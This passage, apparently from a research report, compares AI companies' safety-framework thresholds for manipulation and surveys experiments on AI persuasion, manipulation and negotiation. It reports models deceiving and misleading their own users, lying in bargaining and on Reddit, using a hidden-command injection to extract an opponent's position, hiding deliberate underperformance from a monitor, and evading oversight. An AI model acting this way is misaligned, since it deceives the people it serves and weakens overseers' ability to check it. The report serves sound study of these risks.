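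Long-range Autonomy is also a poor match for strategic ability, because its definition concerns the length of a task and includes little about opponents. A model could qualify by working through hundreds of steps on an undefended computer network.

### The argument over removing persuasion

The best argument for the removal is that companies can catch influence operations after release. A campaign to manipulate opinion takes many messages over a long time, so investigators have a chance to notice the pattern and close the accounts before it does much damage. Somebody who gets a working recipe for a pathogen may need the model only once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy document in place by May 2026, also describes many manipulation risks as "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than through evaluations beforehand.

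OpenAI also argues that much of the remedy lies outside any one company. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which works on ways to record where content came from, and it has supported state legislation on this in Florida and California. An AI safety researcher interviewed anonymously for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. The researcher considered such persuasion hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion does have both good and bad uses, and a doctor trying to get a patient to stop smoking needs some of the same skills as a propagandist.

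Monitoring does find influence operations and scams, though nobody knows how many campaigns it misses. They were two of the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's (2026) report on misuse of its models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

But monitoring is a weak reason not to test. OpenAI both tests and monitors for hacking and biology, and usage monitoring is one of the safeguards it suggests against malicious users in those fields. A test before release helps a company decide how strict the monitoring should be. Monitoring also works only when the company runs the model itself, so it doesn't help once someone has stolen the weights. And it comes too late if a model manipulates the company's own staff before release.

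Stein-Perlman agreed with removing persuasion and was not very worried about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. He remained "somewhat worried" about manipulation and deception. This distinction is sensible because writing excellent campaign leaflets and deceiving a security officer pose threats that have little in common, though both were scored on the same scale in 2023. Version 2 keeps some of what worried him in its two Research Categories on autonomy and safeguards, but sets no thresholds for them.

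Others objected to the removal itself. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of Brookings thought OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave less priority to particular risks just as AI systems were getting closer to posing them.

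The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the fifth criterion. He argued that persuasion could be impossible to reverse once it began, because the model might also persuade the people who would otherwise stop it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince its testers that it was far below that level. He also did not think a society-wide response could cope with such a model, even with advance warning.

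Mowshowitz is right about the extreme case. Remedying a harm requires someone who recognises it and wants to put it right, and very strong persuasion could leave no such person. His objection is much weaker for a model that is only as persuasive as a newspaper columnist, because the columnist's readers can still hear the other side and change their minds again. So removing the old Medium level is easier to defend than removing the old Critical one. A threshold can be useful long before a model reaches it, as when OpenAI defined Critical hacking ability in 2023, years before GPT-6 Astra had it. OpenAI could have dropped the lower persuasion levels and kept the top one.

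### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its safety framework. It had tested persuasion in its first Gemini models but left it out of the Gemini 2.5 safety summary. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, building on the company's research into how models manipulate people. A Critical Capability Level is Google's name for a capability threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no precautions.

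The next revision, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the threshold. A model reaches it if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. A high score in a persuasion experiment would therefore not be enough, since Google would also have to judge what harm could follow. The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or give a number for "severe".

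Google labels the threshold "exploratory", describes research in the area as nascent, and warns that it may change the threshold substantially. If a model did reach it, the formal consequences would be the same as for weapons or hacking. Before releasing the model outside the company, Google would have to develop and test safeguards and produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends the same level of security for the model's weights as for weapons and hacking, including protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

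Google's reasons for not recommending even stronger security are that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society has workable defences against it. The case for OpenAI's removal of persuasion rests on similar reasons. Google used them to justify avoiding burdensome precautions, but it kept a threshold. That seems the better conclusion, because a company has more time to respond to slow harm but still needs to know whether its model can cause it.

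Google's policy does give manipulation less attention than weapons in one respect. The April 2026 revision introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and it has one for weapons but none for manipulation. Another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when it is good enough at learning about its surroundings and getting around basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This level concerns deceiving overseers, and it is the closest Google comes to a threshold for strategic ability.

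### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has no threshold for a model's ability to persuade the public. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. Hacking has no threshold of its own either, so a preference for technical abilities over social ones doesn't fully explain why persuasion is left out. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that it studies cybersecurity and election integrity as separate matters.

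Social ability matters in this policy mainly when a model uses it against the people in charge. The threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic's first concern is that a system inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge its own safety. To show that such a system is safe, a developer might offer evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or manipulate users.

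This threshold includes a good deal of strategic ability, since sabotage that nobody notices requires planning around what overseers will check. One of the main claims about sabotage risk in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is that Claude Opus 4.6 had limited abilities for hidden reasoning and for acting on its own, including on long software tasks. This kind of argument weakens as models get better at long tasks. The report also covers how a model might sabotage decisions within a major government, which could well involve misleading officials. Anthropic's policy can therefore account for manipulation used for sabotage, but it doesn't set a level at which a persuasive but obedient model becomes too dangerous to give to a propagandist.

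The table compares the three companies' own frameworks, leaving out the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for regulators.

| Ability | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the public | Outside the framework | Exploratory threshold | No threshold |
| Deceiving or evading overseers | Research Category | Lower-level threshold | Part of the threshold for misaligned AI |
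| Pursuing a goal over a long period | Research Category | No separate threshold | Part of the threshold for misaligned AI |
| Negotiating, building coalitions, spotting lies | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

### What European law adds

Company safety frameworks came before most of the law. They served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But the European rules now require more on manipulation than OpenAI or Anthropic chose to put in their own policies.

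Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to assess and mitigate four main risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. They can use the Code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof that they do, according to its list of objectives in Zacherl's online edition. An earlier draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, and Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with it.

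The Code requires a separate assessment for manipulation, but it lists long-horizon planning only as a capability that can contribute to a risk. A company should consider a model's planning ability when it works out how the model could cause harm, for example by running a long cyberattack, but it doesn't have to assess that ability separately.

Partly because of these rules, OpenAI and Anthropic now have two frameworks each, one expressing their own priorities and one for regulators. (California's SB 53 also requires developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains.) Anthropic's framework for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers harmful manipulation, and Anthropic says it sets out a tiered system for evaluating models against the risks it lists. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls its view of what best practice should be,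 has no such category. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes Google's keeping to a single document. Unlike Anthropic, Google includes manipulation in the policy it presents as its own.

OpenAI's document for regulators sets a much lower bar for severe harm than its 2025 framework. The document counts any incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It defines three tiers of ability each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which makes it hard for the company to decide that a model has become too persuasive. In its short paragraph on manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

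OpenAI also defines the risk in a way that suits its preferred solution, monitoring. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns aimed at public opinion, which monitoring has the best chance of catching. The Code's definition also covers manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, which could be harder to detect. A model that spent a month winning the trust of one finance minister would send few messages, and most of them might look like good advice.

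The loss-of-control tiers are more specific about social and strategic ability. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitors that read its reasoning. Astra may have been close to this when it hid its deliberate failure from a monitor, though one such test doesn't show that it can evade a variety of methods. A Tier 3 model can follow detailed plans without detection and gain resources "against active countermeasures", which is strategic ability in the full sense because its opponents fight back. OpenAI says these tiers are exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement.

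## How persuasive are AI models, in experiments and in the world?

In experiments, AI models have clearly passed the Medium level of OpenAI's old persuasion scale and now also beat trained persuaders. Outside experiments, there is little sign of anything close to the "country-wide change agent" of the High level. Researchers disagree about why this gap exists, and the reason affects how much a company could learn about danger from a persuasion test.

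### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI models with skilled humans. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and AISI, preregistered four experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

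In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human persuader or an AI model, and then rated the stance again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. A persuader's score is the average shift in agreement compared with the neutral chats.

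The models raised people's scores by about 12.9 points on average, so a person who would otherwise have ended up at 40 would end up at about 53. The table shows the results for human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with neutral chat | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
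| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and the other leads pool all three.)

Among the human persuaders, the tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations each. In the first two experiments, which involved 275 human persuaders, the researchers found no individual who was reliably better than the average model. Among participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked to a model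 ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment tested whether the advantage extends to behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. This seems right, since someone may happily give away part of a bonus they received minutes ago but refuse to set up the monthly payment a charity would usually prefer.

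Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave participants in the donation experiment another £1, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. This may not matter to someone who only needs to get a signature that day, but someone trying to change a country's politics would have to persuade people repeatedly.

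### Insight or information?

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap, first by training the humans. They invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a tool for practising against the AI, reviewing their old conversations and seeing what a model would have written at any point. After eight hours with the tool, the debaters had improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

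The researchers then limited how quickly and how much the models could write. A model normally replied almost at once and wrote 294 words, whereas an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to the number of factual claims in a conversation. An unconstrained model made about 37 checkable claims and a constrained one about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Participants also rated constrained models about 12 points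 lower than unconstrained ones on both strength of argument and how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower on feeling understood.

AI models therefore beat champion debaters mostly because they supplied more information, and did so faster. The models lost their lead when they were limited to a slower typing speed. If they had been winning because they read people better than the debaters did, they should have kept some of it.

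But even at human speed and length, the models matched some of the best debaters in the world and were roughly five points ahead of ordinary people, so the experiment doesn't show that models lack social insight. The models may have persuaded people differently from the debaters, though. Coaching increased the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down models made about 12 and did no better. The debaters may have picked better claims, or done something else useful that a count of claims misses. Extra claims may also add little after the first few.

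The set-up left little room for social skill to matter. In the first three experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found this the most effective strategy. The human persuaders were free to use other strategies, and in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, describes an even larger AISI experiment in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). In that experiment, 19 models argued about politics with more than 42,000 people, and tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

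Presenting facts may work best for a stranger who has fifteen minutes to discuss a policy question. But to talk an engineer into bending a security rule, a persuader has to work out what that engineer fears and whom they trust. A company that tested persuasion only with these experiments would learn little about that ability.

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI, regardless of its skill. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them regarded an AI's opinion as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Hackenburg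 and colleagues didn't tell participants what they were talking to, so this effect probably explains little of the models' lead. It could, however, add to the influence of a chatbot that identifies itself as AI.

### Orders to manipulate

Persuading someone with true facts is fairly benign, but Google DeepMind has tested less benign ways to change people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. So Google has gone back to testing persuasion on people.

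The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant saw a one-sided case about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read it on flip cards. The others discussed the subject with Gemini, which pursued a hidden goal for at least five exchanges. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent anything.

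Afterwards the researchers checked whether people's views had strengthened or reversed. They also asked people to act, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus on the investment they had chosen. The investments, supplements and charities were all fictitious, because it would be unethical to talk people into real harm.

On public policy, both versions of Gemini were better than the cards at strengthening views, flipping them and getting people to sign petitions, but not at getting them to donate. In finance, both versions changed more views than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus, but not to consult a financial adviser. On health, the manipulative version flipped more preferences than the cards did, but the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference someone already had. Neither version had a significant effect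 on what people did about their health.

Comparing the version of Gemini that was told to manipulate with the version that wasn't is more useful for judging ability. A language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the version told to manipulate was no more effective on public policy, and in finance it did better only at strengthening views. The instructions helped more clearly on health, where Gemini flipped people's preferences only when told to manipulate.

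Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict whether they succeed. For companies, counting tactics in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for experiments with thousands of people. Such a count measures a model's propensity to manipulate, and a model that seldom uses crude pressure may be more persuasive than one that uses it often.

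However, the experiments compared Gemini with a set of cards, not with a human persuader. They show that a conversation with Gemini often changes more minds than reading does, but not whether Gemini is better or worse at manipulation than a human con artist. Results from one country may also not apply to another, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's announcement of the research, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

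### Advice at work

In all these experiments, the model tries to persuade people who haven't worked with it before. But many people now use AI as an assistant that does part of their job. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an October test of the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

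For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to work out whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or closing it. Along the way they faced four decisions with two defensible answers each, such as whether to weight every farm equally or give large farms more weight.

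A coin flip determined which side the agent would favour on each of the four decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that side, but to concede if the data clearly supported the other side.

Across the four decisions, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six analysts guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's opinions were random.

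The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's opinion shifted it by 17 percentage points, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. But the analysts' recommendations depended on their earlier decisions. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the coin flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more popular one.

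It's debatable how much of this is persuasion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German report on the study, notes that in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of them the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, where the first figure mentioned in a discussion pulls later ones towards it. Many analysts may simply have accepted a sensible default when either answer would have done. A human colleague who spoke first might have had as much influence, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. The analysts were also new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis.

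This should make the result more worrying for a safety evaluation. The agent told no lies and needed no special talent for persuasion. It only had to give one side of the case, usually first, to someone who was already relying on it. Some takeover scenarios begin with an AI system in this position inside a company or a government. Even when Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent no side to argue for, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so a model's own leanings could reach everyone who uses it.

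### Looking for effects in the world

Linch's best guess, as of September 2026, is that AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional in persuasive ability, where professionals are judged at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. This is well below what the contest with the debaters suggests. Linch accepts that result but thinks such experiments are contrived, and puts more weight on a general impression that AI persuasion has had little reach or impact in the world. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly than Hackenburg and colleagues do, including capturing attention, building relationships, shaping what a whole society takes for granted and even inventing new ideologies.

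Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. A model could be the best in the world at a 14-minute policy argument and still be a mediocre salesperson, because a good salesperson also has to get the meeting and leave the customer willing to meet again.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in last month's US midterm elections and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who lost badly, did about 90% of that spending. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have done better than their polls if the advertisements had changed many minds, but in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns also used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. In one such campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed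 in the conversation for an hour or more.

The evidence from advertisements is weak. When an advertisement that a campaign made with AI fails, we learn little about how persuasive a model is in conversation. A four-point polling error can also have many causes, and would easily hide a small effect in the other direction.

The chatbot figures are better evidence, because they come from the kind of conversation that the experiments tested. If a campaign texted a million voters, 17,000 replied, and each of those moved by 12.9 points, as people did in the laboratory, the average across the million would move by about 0.2 points. If the effect then faded as it did in the follow-up survey, only about 0.03 points would remain some months later. Polls would not detect a change that small, even if the laboratory results were correct.

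Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. It also includes only operations that OpenAI caught, and more skilful ones are presumably harder to catch.

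### The Reddit experiment

A covert test by researchers at the University of Zurich points the other way. They ran anonymous accounts with GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts appear to have been more successful at changing minds than 98% of the forum's users. OpenAI had earlier put the same model at only about the 78th percentile, based on contractors' ratings of similar arguments. The Zurich researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

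Linch finds the percentile less striking than how readily the model lied. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The lying makes the comparison with honest users unfair, but it also makes the test a more realistic guide to danger, since fraudsters and propagandists will lie too. An approved experiment can't easily reproduce this kind of deception. Google's study deceived participants about the investments and supplements, but the researchers told them the truth afterwards and kept the stakes to a small bonus.

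The test is good evidence that GPT-4o, now an old model, could change the minds of people who had not signed up for an experiment. It doesn't show that the model could get people to listen in the first place. People who post on r/ChangeMyView are asking strangers to argue with them, so the accounts had a willing audience, which the campaigns' chatbots almost never got. The test also compared the model with users who were writing for fun, not with professionals.

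### Why so little shows up

The simplest explanation for the gap between experiments and the world is that AI can't make people listen. Simon calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder. Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have volunteered to read long messages and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants about £12 an hour, accept much of this. They note that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

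Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon cites a study in which Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but it is far from the almost free persuasion that OpenAI foresaw in 2023, because AI lowers only the cost of talking to people, not the cost of reaching them.

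Another possibility is that few people have seriously tried. Most of the AI money in the midterms went into advertisements, and only a few campaigns used chatbots. OpenAI's rules restrict political campaigning with its models, which may have put others off. If this is the main reason, the lack of visible effects is weak evidence of what models can do, and effects could appear as soon as one campaign finds a method that works. Hackenburg and colleagues point to reports that campaigns and covert operations already hold two-way conversations through AI. But campaigns are eager to win and copy each other quickly, so if chatbots worked as well on voters as they do on paid participants, more campaigns would probably be using them by now.

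The effects could also be real but unseen. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If those conversations shift opinions a little, the change needn't favour the party that spent the most on AI, so Tadepalli's comparison with the polls wouldn't detect it. People are also bad at noticing what has persuaded them, as the analysts showed when they repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. This explanation fits almost any absence of evidence, but it deserves some credit because Anthropic found a large effect that its participants hadn't noticed. Anthropic could detect the effect only because it had assigned the agent's opinions at random. No one randomises the advice people get from chatbots every day, so similar effects there could go unnoticed.

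For elections and propaganda, the first explanation probably matters most. A response rate of 1.7% is enough to make a very persuasive chatbot look useless, and better arguments won't persuade voters who never open the message. This supports OpenAI's view that ordinary influence operations are a slow and manageable harm, at least for now.

The evidence is much less reassuring about people who already work with AI. An official who asks an agent to compare two policies will read the answer, and so will a safety researcher who asks one whether a new model's test results look normal. AI persuasion is easiest to look for in elections because they produce polls and results that anyone can check. Decisions inside a ministry or an AI company leave no such record, and if an agent influenced them, the people who made them might well remember the reasoning as their own.

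## How well do AI models negotiate, build coalitions and spot deception?

Someone who is haggling over a price, choosing an ally or hiding a secret has a plan that a model must work out, unlike the listener in the persuasion experiments. Researchers have tested AI models in all these situations, mostly through games. The best models now do about as well as the students they play against in bargaining and in a game of alliances, but there is much less evidence that they can tell when somebody is lying. Most of the tests also use other models as opponents, and a model that outwits another model might not outwit a person.

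### Creating value and claiming it

A bargaining test usually gives each side a private walk-away value, the worst price it should accept. Suppose the seller of a house has another offer of $400,000, and the buyer could get a similar house elsewhere for $450,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $50,000 to divide. A sale at $430,000 gives the seller $30,000 of that, or 60%. Neither side knows the other's figure, so each has to guess what price the other will accept.

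The two sides can increase the $50,000 only if they negotiate over more than price. Suppose a job candidate would give up $10,000 in salary to work from home one day a week, and this would cost the employer only $2,000. Agreeing to it creates $8,000 of value, which the two sides can share by adjusting the salary. Negotiation researchers distinguish creating value in this way from claiming it, which means getting a large share of the total. An employer who is very good at holding down salaries may never learn that the candidate wants to work from home.

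*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills on business students who had just taken a negotiation course. After reading their private instructions, the sides exchanged messages for up to six rounds. A program converted the terms of any deal into a payoff for each side, and each got its walk-away value if there was no deal.

When GPT-5 played the buyer in a property sale where only the price was negotiable, it took an average of 60.3% of the gains. The students did better in a job negotiation with several issues, after some extra coaching on trade-offs between issues. They took 53.8% of the gains, though their lead over GPT-5 was small enough to be due to chance. To measure value creation alone, Zhu and colleagues paired students with each other and models with copies of themselves. The students' deals captured 87% of the greatest possible total, compared with 96% for GPT-5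 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.5.

This is good evidence of skill against people, because the opponents were human and had some training. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which students at this level did about as well as professional negotiators. But the students bargained for course credit and a chance in a lottery, in short text chats with a partner they would never deal with again. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so today's best models may well be better.

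The models often lied when they bargained against each other. A language model checked the transcripts and put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, compared with 11% for Grok 4. Lying did not help much. Even always lying to an opponent that never lied was associated with a share of the gains only about 3 percentage points larger.

### Do stronger models get better deals?

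Anthropic tested this with real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them. (One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.)

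The company also ran three other versions of the market, purely for research. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Opus agents closed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12.

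The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, employees gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. All the bargaining was between Claude agents, so the experiment shows that a stronger model can out-negotiate a weaker one, but not how either would do against a human seller.

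A stronger model doesn't always win, however. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had OpenAI models bargain as buyers and sellers in a simulated supply chain. In a version with a large profit to divide, GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 per deal as the buyer, while the much older and weaker GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349. GPT-5.2 agreed to more even splits. These figures leave out deals in which either side accepted a loss, so they exclude some of the worst blunders. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining score, except among Gemini models.

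GPT-5.2's result may reflect its default behavior more than its ability. A model that tends to split things evenly might drive a harder bargain if its user asked it to. An MIT-led competition shows how much such instructions can matter. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents and then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the instructions.

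In a negotiation competition between AI agents, those instructed to be warm reached more deals, while those instructed to be dominant gained more from the deals they reached. The entry that claimed the most value cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Its opponents were among the least satisfied in the competition. Another entry's agent prepared at length before each negotiation by listing its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

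In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's employees gave brief instructions about tone in an interview of less than ten minutes, while the best competition entries laid out a whole method. In a safety evaluation, a model's score with a simple prompt could therefore be well below what a determined user would get from it.

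The user's involvement also affects how well agents negotiate. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between agents for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, with another model playing the user. Sides whose user was available throughout earned 13.7% more on average than sides whose agent had only written instructions. The gains were largest in simple haggling over money. There was no significant gain in two games where the players had to find trades that suited both of them, so the extra money seems to have come from winning a larger share of the existing value rather than from finding deals that were better for both sides.

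The agents also behaved worse when a user was present. Misconduct towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers, roughly doubled. In 14.3% of games the agent misled or pressured its own user, for instance by misreporting an offer. None of this misconduct was linked to better results. When the user sent only stock replies like "I'll leave it to you", the misconduct continued but the extra earnings disappeared.

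AI models often agree to deals too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which put people and models in the same trading game, the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that small OpenAI models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to. Newer models bargain better but still rarely walk away. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models haggle with simulated suppliers and scored how much of the bargaining range each model kept. Accepting the first quote would have scored 0.50. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.81, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

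### Diplomacy

Coalition building is harder to test because it takes at least three parties and enough time for an alliance to form and break. The board game Diplomacy has both. Seven players compete on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling a majority of its 34 supply centres. In each round, the players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Every unit is equally strong, so an attacker usually needs the support of a second unit, often another player's, to take a defended territory. Promises aren't binding, so Italy can agree to help Austria against Turkey and then invade Austria.

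In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. It combined a language model with a separate planning system, and Meta trained it on games between people. Unlike most of these systems, it played against humans. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later analysis, which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy on the board, not better communication. A player can therefore do very well at Diplomacy without being especially good at negotiating.

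Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models that had no special training for Diplomacy. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, just ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K2. Players normally turn against whoever is winning, but o3 stayed on good terms with the others while its army grew.

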